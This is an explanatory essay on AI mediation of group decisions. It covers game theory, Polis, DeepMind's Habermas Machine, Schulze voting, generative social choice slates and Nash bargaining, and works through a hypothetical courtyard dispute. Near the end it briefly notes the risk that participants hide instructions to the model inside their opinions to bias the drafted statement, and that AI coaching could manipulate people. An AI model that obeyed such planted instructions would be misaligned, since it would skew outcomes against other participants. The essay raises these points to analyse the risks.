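# Can AI mediate between individual and collective interests? The case for and against

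## What it means to mediate between one person and a group

In mediation, a third party who represents neither side helps people settle a disagreement but cannot impose an outcome on them. Courts, employers and divorcing couples have long used human mediators. More recently, researchers have proposed using artificial intelligence for parts of the job, mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write. Some of these proposals are for a handful of people and others are for a whole electorate. All of them face the same difficulty, because the group can end up worse off when each person gets what suits them, while an outcome that suits the group can be hard on one person.

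In one hypothetical dispute, twelve households share a courtyard. The paving has cracked, weeds have grown through it, and the residents' association has some money to spend. One family wants a playground, but a nurse who works nights and sleeps by day dreads the noise. Several commuters want a bicycle shed. A retired teacher opposes any plan that involves felling the old lime tree, because he thinks nobody has the right to cut it down, whatever the residents get in return. Nearly everyone wants the weeding done but would prefer that someone else do it.

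### Where individual and collective interest part

The weeding is the simplest of these problems. Two neighbours, A and B, each decide whether to give up a Saturday for it. The numbers below show how good each result is for each neighbour, with A's first.

| | B helps | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A stays home** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by helping and 5 by staying home. If B stays home, A gets 0 by helping and 1 by staying home. So A does better at home whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore stay home and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by helping each other. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin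 Dresher ran in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research body. The dilemma depends on the order of the figures much more than on their exact values. Cheating a helper (5) beats helping each other (3), which beats mutual neglect (1), which beats weeding alone (0).

The neighbours in this story understand each other. A can know exactly what B wants and still stay home, because A gains by not turning up, even after promising to help. A mediator therefore has to do more than get the neighbours talking. The agreement also has to penalize people who break it, perhaps through a rota with a fine, or the neighbours have to meet often enough to punish a no-show next month, as they can in a repeated game.

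With twelve households, the weeding becomes a public-good problem. Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can exclude others from using it. A courtyard lamp is nearly a public good, because it lights the courtyard for every resident, though the gate keeps out people from the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a two-person example that fits. Suppose a lamp costs 150 and each of two neighbours values it at 100. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth buying, and if they split the bill each gains 25. If only one pays, that neighbour loses 50 while the other gains 100 without paying. If neither pays, both get zero. The payoffs have the same order as in the weeding game, and each neighbour has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

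The lamp example also shows an information problem that any mediator faces. To share the bill according to benefit, somebody has to know those two figures of 100. But a resident who expects to be charged based on his answer has a reason to give a low one. Incentives to misreport are part of why it is hard to do preference elicitation, which means finding out what people want and how strongly.

The playground's noise is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that one person's action has for others who had no say in it. A playground can benefit families and be a nuisance to everyone else nearby. The nurse at least has a vote in the residents' association, but the people in the next building, whose bedroom overlooks the courtyard wall, have none. A deal that pleases all twelve households could still be a bad one once those neighbors' sleep is counted. Bargaining can take care of such costs,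 as the economist Ronald Coase argued, when negotiating is easy and those who bear the costs take part, but the people next door are not included.

### Interests and values

The family and the nurse disagree about who gets what, which is a conflict of interests. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* defines this as a discrepancy between two parties' preferences over how to distribute a scarce resource, which here means quiet hours and floor space. The teacher's objection is about values. He thinks cutting down the lime tree would be wrong, and he has no better use in mind for the ground under it. Sociologists have separated the two kinds of conflict since at least Aubert's *Competition and dissensus* (1963). The distinction matters because the standard way to resolve a conflict of interests is a trade, in which each side gives up something it cares about less for something it cares about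 more. The Program on Negotiation's *How Do Parties in Conflict Negotiate Core Beliefs?* warns that such trades are often not possible in disputes over values.

One reason is that a trade needs an exchange rate. Psychologists call a value "sacred" when people treat it as beyond comparison or exchange, and *Omission and Compromise* stresses that such values need not be religious. If the teacher holds the tree sacred in this sense, he would not sell it at any price, and a program that requires a number for the tree has to make one up.

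Asking people to name a price may also do harm. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants on issues they held sacred. Material incentives to compromise increased violent opposition to a deal, while opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values. The effect could be much weaker or absent when neighbours disagree about a lime tree, but the result still raises a concern about any method that works by finding the right price.

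Ordinary negotiation studies offer milder evidence. *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) reports that negotiators driven by values judged their result less favourably than negotiators driven by utility who had objectively the same result. A calculation based only on the terms of the deal would miss this difference. *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?* (Harinck and Druckman, 2017) compared 127 negotiating pairs and found generally lower joint outcomes in a conflict of values than in a conflict over resources. That pattern reversed when the negotiation included an "other affirmation" step, which centred on affirming the other party. So value conflicts are not hopeless, but they seem to need a different kind of work before any trading starts. Part of that work is separating the two kinds of conflict.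 Where the bicycle shed goes is a question of resources, and the teacher may be flexible about it once the tree is no longer up for negotiation.

### What human mediators do

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of 13.6 years of experience. The mediators' work starts well before the parties meet, when they contact each party, find out whether they are willing to take part, and screen for dangers such as domestic violence. In the session, they let people air their grievances and then ask questions, often about why someone wants what they are demanding. In a textbook parable, two people fight over an orange, but one wants the pulp and the other the rind, so cutting it in half would give each of them less than they could have had. The courtyard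 dispute may be similar. If the family wants the children outdoors after school and the nurse needs silence until three, the hours they want hardly overlap.

Thirteen of the 21 mentioned the caucus, a private talk with each side in turn. In a caucus, the mediator can ask questions that would embarrass a person in front of an opponent, such as whether they could pay the sum they just offered. Each side has to trust the mediator with information the other side does not have.

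The mediator has no authority to make an agreement binding. The parties must first sign it, or a court must approve it. One mediator described a case that reopened a year later because a spouse had not yet gone over the terms with a lawyer and would not sign. The principals' own approval of an outcome before it binds them is called ratification.

In practice, though, mediation is less neutral than its definition. Several business and small-claims mediators in the study recommend solutions. One mediator described talking a husband out of terms that would have left his wife homeless. Another recalled a school dispute between Central American and Armenian students in which his junior colleague began using Spanish slang with the Central American students and scolding them. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled. A stricter role is available to people who want to avoid this.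 A facilitator guides a live discussion but does not try to influence the outcome.

### Mapping opinion before language models

Interviews and caucuses are impractical with two thousand people. Polis, an open-source web platform from 2012, was an attempt to get something useful from a crowd of that size without any person or machine interpreting what the crowd wrote. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software stores the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement, coded +1, −1 and 0, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. The top two are used to draw a flat map on which people who vote alike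 appear near each other. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into two to five opinion groups.

The most interesting part for mediation is the score that Polis gives each statement. For every group *g* the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement,

P(g) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g),

and then multiplies these probabilities across the groups. Say one group has 90 per cent of the participants and another has 10 per cent. A statement with 90 per cent support in the large group and 20 per cent in the small one would win about 83 per cent of a plain vote, but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 65 per cent support in both groups scores 0.42. The multiplication rewards agreement across the divide, and a big group cannot make up for a small group's refusal by being big.

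In 2015 a Taiwanese consultation process called vTaiwan used Polis to gather views on whether and how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part. After moderation, and after the software dropped anyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants split into a pro-Uber and an anti-Uber group, but both groups supported liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation. The wording of a statement could determine whether it divided them. The anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

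Small and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Polis needs dozens of people, so twelve households are probably too few. It copes badly with questions that ask people to rank options, and their own example is what colour to paint a bike shed. It also relies on well-meaning moderators, who can bias the result when they choose the opening statements and remove others. Polis does not write new statements, so if no participant types the sentence that would unite the groups, it will not appear on the map. A successor paper, *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), discusses adding language models to the platform.

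### Three roles for an AI in the courtyard

A language model can work with what people actually wrote, and that opens up roles which Polis could not fill.

The AI could draft a short group statement for all twelve households to endorse. Each resident types a paragraph, and the AI returns something like "Keep the lime tree, put the shed by the north wall, and allow ball games from three until seven." Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, examine this role through the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts many candidate statements and predicts how each participant would rank them. Such a system receives only the participants' opinions and, later, their criticisms of the draft. Its power comes from choosing the options, because residents can vote a statement down but cannot vote for one that the AI never showed them. Tessler and colleagues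 point out that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the system would serve fluent neighbours better. The participants also never talk to each other, which spares them social pressure but means that each resident knows the others' views only through the AI's text.

An AI can also compute a bargain. Suppose the family would pay up to €900 to have the playground, and the nurse would accept it in return for €400 towards better windows. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off than no deal, and negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement. To find it, the AI needs information much more sensitive than an opinion: how strongly each person wants each thing, and the disagreement point, which is what each gets if the talks fail (here, the cracked courtyard as it stands). This role also concentrates power more,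 because whoever picks the payment decides how to divide a €500 gain between the two. The Nash bargaining solution is only one of several rules for picking it.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched an imaginary agent that would display such a zone during live talks, and then criticised their own design. If a lawyer made an outrageous demand as a tactic, the agent would display it as a genuine position and the zone would shrink. One of their interviewees had already encountered a related problem, when an AI suggested a settlement figure that became an anchor and the talks got stuck. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a suggestion can influence talks even when the AI has no authority to impose it.

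Or each household could have its own personal agent, an AI system that speaks, negotiates or votes for one person, its principal. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public platform on this idea. A user's agent interviews them, keeps a written memory of their views, and joins discussions on a schedule while they are away, submitting an opinion and ranking candidate statements. The user can later edit or withdraw any of this, and gets a weekly email with one recent action to review. Such an agent keeps a lasting record of its principal across every topic, which neither of the other roles requires. It can also act before its principal has checked what it will say, so the principal can only correct it afterwards, and may miss the action if they don't open the email.

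Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from memory alone resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649. This is a warning sign because the model may have fallen back on its own habits where it had too little information about the user. The comparison does not establish the cause, however, and only 33 opinions came from interviews, against 766 from memory.

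Strictly speaking, a personal agent is not a mediator, because it is designed to take one person's side. Twelve such agents would still need a way to combine their positions into one plan. HABERMOLT uses a social choice rule for this, a fixed procedure that turns individual rankings into a single group choice.

### Where supporters and critics divide

Mediation might improve a group's decisions or merely shift them. Suppose the twelve households endorse a statement that an AI drafted. Supporters would say that the residents found an agreement they had been missing. A critic would ask whether the residents would have endorsed a rather different statement just as readily. If so, the AI's drafting, not the residents' choice, determined what happens to the courtyard.

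A separate doubt about personal agents is whether loyalty to their principals also serves the group. An agent that bargains tirelessly for the nurse protects her from being outvoted or worn down, and supporters expect that many such agents, bargaining with little effort, would find deals that busy people never get round to making. But the weeding game went wrong even though both players served their own interests perfectly. The answer depends on whether the agents can make agreements that hold, and on who has no agent bargaining for them in the courtyard, such as the people next door.

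Finally, can anyone check the mediator's influence? The Armenian students could see which group the junior mediator was chatting with, and they left. Residents reading a finished paragraph on a screen would need another way to tell whether it was biased towards the playground, and someone to complain to if it was.

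## The case for an AI that drafts statements a group can share

The political scientist James Fishkin names three goals for a democratic process: everyone's voice should count equally, as many people as possible should take part, and participants should think the issue through. Fishkin's trilemma is the claim that these goals conflict, so anyone who consults a large public has to compromise on at least one. A referendum is open to everyone and counts votes equally, but many voters will have given the question little thought. An online forum has room for everyone and for long arguments, but organised groups can take it over. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents discuss an issue over several sessions, does well on equality and careful thought, but it costs a lot and has few seats.

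*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, by Tessler and colleagues, makes the supporters' case and opens with the American rules on who gets a donated kidney. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the rules might be unfair to the elderly and other groups. A 20-year process, with many rounds of public consultation involving patients, doctors and advocates, produced a new ten-variable formula that won wide praise.

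Supporters hope that a language model could do much of the slow work in such a consultation by reading what everybody wrote, drafting a text, collecting objections and redrafting. Each additional participant would then create almost no extra work, so far more people could take part. The program would process every opinion in the same way, whether or not its writer is good at dominating a meeting. And each person would still have to write down reasons and respond to a draft, which takes more thought than ticking a box. This last point is probably the weakest part of the argument. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) summarises a talk that year in which Tessler himself called the approach "minimally deliberative", in reply to a scholar who doubted that it was deliberation in the full sense.

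### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes how the system works and how it was tested.

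A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. They write in private, so the system works like a mediator who only meets with each party separately.

A language model takes in all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. The model is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers trained further on statements earlier participants rated highly.

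A second and much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates. Its training data came from people who had ranked real statements, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs of the form "this person preferred statement *a* to statement *b*". From the pairs the model learned to give every statement a score *r* for every person, such that

P(person prefers *a* to *b*) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

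This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If two statements have equal scores, the person is equally likely to prefer either. If one scores a point higher, the probability that the person prefers it is about 73 per cent. Sorting the 16 scores gives that person's predicted ranking.

The Habermas Machine then combines the five predicted rankings to choose a winner, using a social choice rule called the Schulze method. It ignores how strongly each person likes or dislikes a statement. A predecessor experimented with combining scores directly, but adding scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's. Tessler and colleagues warn in their later paper, on democratic deliberation, that this may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option.

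### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Suppose the twelve households in the courtyard are choosing between three drafts. Draft A allows ball games in the afternoon, draft B proposes a small playground, and draft C proposes only a bicycle shed. The households rank the drafts as follows.

| Households | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

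The method starts by comparing the drafts two at a time. Eight households prefer A to B and four prefer B to A, so A beats B. B beats C by 9 to 3, and C beats A by 7 to 5, so no draft beats both of the others.

The Schulze method breaks the circle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as the weakest victory in it. A beats B with 8 votes and B beats C with 9, so the chain from A to C has strength 8. C beats A directly with 7 votes, so A ranks ahead of C despite losing their direct contest. A also ranks ahead of B, because its direct victory has strength 8 while the chain from B through C to A has strength 7, so draft A wins.

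The Habermas Machine's designers had a particular reason to want this rule, because a language model asked for 16 drafts will often write several that are nearly the same, and under ordinary voting near-copies split their supporters' votes. Suppose seven households want a playground and five do not. If the model writes two almost identical drafts for the playground and one against it, the seven supporters might split four and three, and the draft against would win with five votes. Under the Schulze method, each playground draft still beats the opposing draft by 7 to 5, so a playground draft wins. Voting theorists call this resistance to near-copies independence of clones.

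### From simulated votes to real ones

The rankings so far are predictions, and nobody has voted yet. The system repeats the procedure to produce several winning drafts. The participants then see these drafts for the first time and rank them, and the same Schulze rule selects a winner. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft to write new versions, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the first-round winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

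The simulated election decides which statements get onto the participants' ballot. When the researchers removed parts of the system to find out which mattered, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements, Tessler and colleagues report in the later paper. They also concede that, in the step before the election, the 2024 system did nothing to ensure that the 16 drafts represented a range of views, beyond checking that no two were exactly the same.

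### What the 2024 experiments found

The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. Tessler and colleagues registered their sample sizes and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

The comparison with human mediators used 75 groups of six, with one randomly chosen member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each one their group liked best. The other members then saw one statement from the machine and one from the human. They preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

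That is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The contest also tested only one part of a mediator's job, since the humans could not ask anyone a question or revise their text after criticism. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements, but its lead in endorsement held up when the researchers controlled for length. Its speed may matter more than the size of its lead, since it needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

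A panel of 155 people who had not been in the groups judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like the writer's own opinion. The paper's opening summary also lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but in the detailed results the panel saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

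The critiques seem to have improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might prefer a later draft just because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 participants. Everybody wrote critiques, but some of the new drafts came from a machine that had not received them. Participants gave higher rankings to the drafts that used the critiques.

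### Less division, and in which direction

To measure how united each group was, the researchers asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They then subtracted the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after the sessions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

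Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. When the researchers had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without a group statement, the score did not change. But opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the benefit may come from having any good common statement, whoever drafts it.

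People said their view had not changed in 60 per cent of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent.

An obvious fear is that a machine built to maximise approval will write for the majority. The researchers tested for this by converting every opinion and every group statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then placing each text on a line that runs from "disagree" to "agree". They could then ask what mixture of the members' positions best accounts for the position of the group statement:

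position of statement ≈ w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position.

The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Its weight *w* in the first drafts was 0.29, exactly proportional to its size. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so the revision gave dissenters somewhat more than their share of the text.

This is only partly reassuring. The measure misses a good deal of what people meant, since their positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the ratings they had given. A statement could also sit closer to the minority on this line and still leave out the one thing the minority cared about. And although the statements leaned towards the minority, people's opinions moved, on the whole, towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent.

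### The representative sample

Volunteers from a crowdsourcing site may be unusually comfortable with this kind of task. The researchers therefore worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies, to find 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Endorsement of the statements was about as high as before, and division fell again.

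Because all the groups had the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move.

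The asylum result matters politically because a minority view became a narrow majority. The shift could mean that people who think together tend to reach similar conclusions, as Habermas would have predicted, or that the model's statements favoured one side and swayed the groups. Tessler and colleagues tested the second explanation by checking whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side also moved further towards agreement. They found no significant relationship, but with a sample of this size, the test could easily have missed a small effect. The assembly also heard from no experts, unlike a normal citizens' assembly, so participants had only their own knowledge and the machine's text to rely on.

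These 2024 results come from a model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, and later trials have tested AI mediation in other settings. But a newer model is not automatically better at the job. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model with no special training for the ranking task, predicted people's preferences less accurately than the small purpose-built model. The smaller model benefited from training on thousands of real rankings, and anyone building such a system for a different country or language would presumably have to collect new ones.

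### A slate for a group that will stay divided

Some questions do not suit a single group statement. Opponents and defenders of legal abortion could perhaps all sign a paragraph saying that the subject is difficult and deserves respect, but it would leave out almost everything either side believes. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. In a group of *n* people with *k* statements, each statement represents about *n*/*k* people. A reader of the slate learns which views exist in the group and roughly how common each is.

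Polis can already pick a representative set of statements, but only from those its users submitted. Fish and colleagues want to choose from every statement anyone could write. Nobody can list all of those, so their method uses a language model to answer two kinds of query.

A discriminative query asks how person *i* would rate statement *a*, a rating written as u(i, a). A generative query takes a set of people *S* and a number *r*, and asks for a new statement whose *r*-th highest rating within *S* is as high as possible. If *S* is four neighbours and *r* = 4, the goal is a statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible, which may be bland. Only the highest rating counts when *r* = 1, so the goal is a statement that suits one neighbour perfectly, even if it annoys the rest.

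The method builds the slate in rounds. With twelve households and three statements, each statement must represent four households. The first generative query searches for the statement that a group of four households would rate most highly. The method adds that statement to the slate, removes the four households that like it best from the pool, and repeats the search among the remaining eight.

Fish and colleagues prove that a slate built this way has a property they call balanced justified representation. In plain words, a group that is big enough to deserve a statement, and united enough to agree on one, will not go completely unrepresented. To state it exactly, let m(i) be the statement that the method matches to person *i*, with each statement matched to *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. Then there is no set of people *S*, statement *a* and rating level *t* for which all three of these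 hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- u(i, a) ≥ t for every person *i* in *S*
- u(i, m(i)) < t for every person *i* in *S*

To prove this, suppose such a set exists, and take the first of its members to leave the pool. Just before that member left, the whole set was still in the pool, so the query could have returned *a*, which at least *n*/*k* people rate at *t* or higher. At least *n*/*k* people must therefore rate the statement it returned at *t* or higher too. So the departing member got a statement they rate at *t* or higher, which contradicts the third condition.

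Suppose four households in the courtyard would each give 5 out of 6 to "The lime tree stays, whatever else we do." Under the guarantee, a slate can't leave all four with statements they would rate below 5, but it can leave three of them in that position, because one well-represented member is enough. If the retired teacher is the only person who feels strongly about the tree, the guarantee doesn't protect him, since it covers only groups of at least four households. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger version, which would rule out a slate if all the members of a large enough group preferred some other statement to the ones they got, but they show that sometimes no slate can meet it.

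### How well a real model answers the queries

The proof assumes perfect answers, which no language model gives. Fish and colleagues therefore measured how far OpenAI's GPT-4o fell short. They surveyed 100 Americans at length about abortion and had them rate five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The model then predicted a rating that the researchers had held back. It was off by 0.93 points on average. For pairs of ratings that differed, its predictions were in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

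Writing new statements was harder because GPT-4o was poor at working out which people could agree with each other. The researchers therefore had it rate how far each person agreed with a sample of points from the survey answers. A conventional clustering program used those ratings to group like-minded people, and GPT-4o then drafted a statement for each group.

In the August 2024 pilot, the method produced five statements from the answers of 100 respondents. Three were clearly for abortion rights and one was clearly against abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people rated all five, and the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally",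 the top two points on the scale. Only one person chose a rating below "well".

The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the survey answers and asked it for five representative statements. That slate scored 78 on the same measure, so most of the pilot's success came from using a slate and a capable model, and the elaborate procedure added a little. The procedure may have done more to protect groups that a slate might overlook. For the simpler slate, the researchers found nine people whom one statement from the other slate would have represented better, as the guarantee defines it. For their own slate, the largest such group had five people. Both are well short of the 20 that would break the guarantee, although the check covered only the statements on the two slates.

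*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up paper, calls the earlier implementation "largely a proof of concept" and works out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose that predicted ratings are never wrong by more than β points, and that a drafted statement always wins at least a fraction γ of the support that the best possible statement would have won. Leaving aside two further kinds of error, the guarantee then protects only groups at least 1/γ times the normal size, and only when their members' statements fall more than 2β points short. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a group has to be twice the normal size and more than two points worse off before it has a valid complaint. Two points is a large gap on a seven-point scale, and an average error of 0.93 means that some errors are bigger than one point. These are worst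 cases, and the slates did much better in the simulations.

The follow-up also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words, and larger groups get more of those words. Boehmer and colleagues tried this on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Their slate scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a slate produced by simply asking the model for one. GPT-4o rated both slates instead of the residents, so the comparison depends on how well the model predicted what the residents would think. The rating prompt was different from the one that had helped to build the slates.

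### What the researchers say is missing

The designers of these systems do not claim that the systems are ready for public decisions. One reason is scale, although scale is central to the argument from Fishkin's trilemma. The Habermas Machine was tested on groups of up to five people. The technical barrier to larger groups is falling fast, because the amount of text that leading models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But Tessler and colleagues point out in their later paper that a statement a thousand people can endorse may say very little. It would also be hard to check whether the model had invented some of the opinions in it.

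One proposal is to split a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten. An AI would draft a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone, and people could inspect the text at every level. This has not been tried, and it could lose minority objections that a single large group would not. If one person at every table objects to a plan, there are 100 objectors, but each is alone at their table and their point might be dropped in the first round.

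The Habermas Machine also cannot check facts, keep people on topic or moderate abuse. Ill-informed opinions may therefore lead to an ill-informed statement. The 2024 experiments avoided the worst of these problems because the researchers screened the questions beforehand and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which a town council could not always do. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI could brief participants or help them put their views into words, but note that coaching people one-on-one also risks manipulating them.

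The system also relies on people giving their honest opinions, and participants in an experiment have little reason to lie. If a real budget depended on the result, some might exaggerate their views to move the statement closer to their position, and frequent users could learn which exaggerations work. Tessler and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know what a strategic participant would do, or how to detect it. They also leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, how to keep sensitive opinions private, and who should train and run the system.

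Fish and colleagues also worry about bias in the model, and about participants hiding instructions to the model inside an opinion to make it write the statement they want. For high-stakes uses, they recommend a check that does not require trusting the AI. Participants would vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the AI's slate, and the slate would stand only if none of the human statements revealed a large, united group that it had ignored. If one did, the organisers could run the process again or choose a slate using the real votes alone. This check requires people to read and vote on many statements, which is some of the work the AI was meant to save them.

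## The case for an AI that works out a fair bargain

Twelve households could all endorse "a quiet courtyard with room for children" and still disagree about how late ball games may go on and who pays for the nurse's new windows. They would have to bargain over those questions, and people often miss bargains that would suit both sides. A resident who reveals how much she wants something may have to give up more to get it, so she keeps quiet. She may never ask what the family wants because she assumes it must be bad for her. She may not know her own priorities until somebody makes her choose between them.

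A mediator whom both sides trust could avoid much of this by hearing each side in confidence and then proposing a trade, so that neither exposes a weakness to the other. Human mediators already do this in private meetings called caucuses, but their time is expensive. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61 per cent had none in family cases. An AI could interview all twelve households on the same evening.

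The residents would also have to trust whoever runs the software not to read their confessions. One proposed safeguard is a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps even the computer's operator from seeing what a program is doing. It also lets the parties check that the program running is the one they agreed on. This would protect the nurse's secrets, but it wouldn't ensure that the program is fair.

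### The Nash bargaining solution

Even a mediator who knows exactly what everyone wants has to decide which deal to propose. The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash imagines two people who could work together in several ways and who each know what they will get if they don't. He gives every possible deal two numbers, u₁ and u₂, for how good it is for each person. Economists call these numbers utilities. The disagreement point has utilities d₁ and d₂. Among the deals that leave neither person worse off than no deal, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the largest value of

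(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

A deal that gives one person almost nothing scores badly, because the two people's gains are multiplied together and a gain near zero makes the product small. But the gains do not have to be equal, since a large gain for one person can make up for a somewhat smaller gain for the other.

Nash derived the product from a short list of conditions, or axioms, and proved that no other rule meets all of them:

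- No available deal would be better for both people.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Measuring one person's utility in different units does not change which deal wins.
- If some of the losing deals become unavailable, the winning deal still wins.

The proof, which takes less than a page, sets the disagreement point at zero and chooses units so that the deal with the highest product gives each person a gain of exactly 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one, and the lottery's product would be above the maximum of 1. So every available deal fits inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains add up to 2 at most. There, the first two axioms leave only the deal that gives each person 1. By the last axiom,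 that deal remains the solution when the extra deals are removed.

In Nash's own example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, but these gains can't be compared because each man's points are on his own scale. When the two sides can pay each other in money, and a euro is worth about the same to them whatever else happens, the solution gives each the same profit. The family that would pay up to €900 and the nurse who would accept €400 would settle on €650, leaving each €250 better off.

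Nash assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and asked what each should expect to get. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he derived the same solution from a model of the negotiation itself. The solution is therefore partly a prediction of where two expert negotiators would end up, which leaves open whether it is fair. Supporters can still defend using it, because real neighbours are not equally skilled. A mediator that applied Nash's rule would give a shy or exhausted resident the deal she would have got if she bargained as well as everybody else.

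### Three plans, three rules

Suppose only the family and the nurse are bargaining, and the association can afford only three plans. If the two can't agree, the courtyard stays cracked and each gets 0.

| Plan | Family | Nurse | Sum | Product | Worse-off household gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large playground | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Small playground, fixed hours | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Garden with a sandpit | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

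A mediator that maximises the sum would propose the large playground. One that follows Nash's rule would propose the small playground, and one that does the best it can for the worse-off household would propose the garden. All three rules have respectable defenders. The choice of rule determines what the residents build, and whoever draws up the list of plans has similar power over the outcome.

A practical advantage of Nash's rule is that its choice doesn't depend on the scale each person uses. Suppose the nurse had used a scale ten times as large, so that the plans are worth 20, 40 and 50 to her. Her wishes are the same, but the garden now has the highest sum, and the large playground is now best for the worse-off household, which is now the family. The two rules have swapped answers. The small playground still has the highest Nash product, because all three products have grown tenfold.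 A mediator that uses sums or worst-off scores has to know that a point means the same to both people, and nobody has a reliable way to check that.

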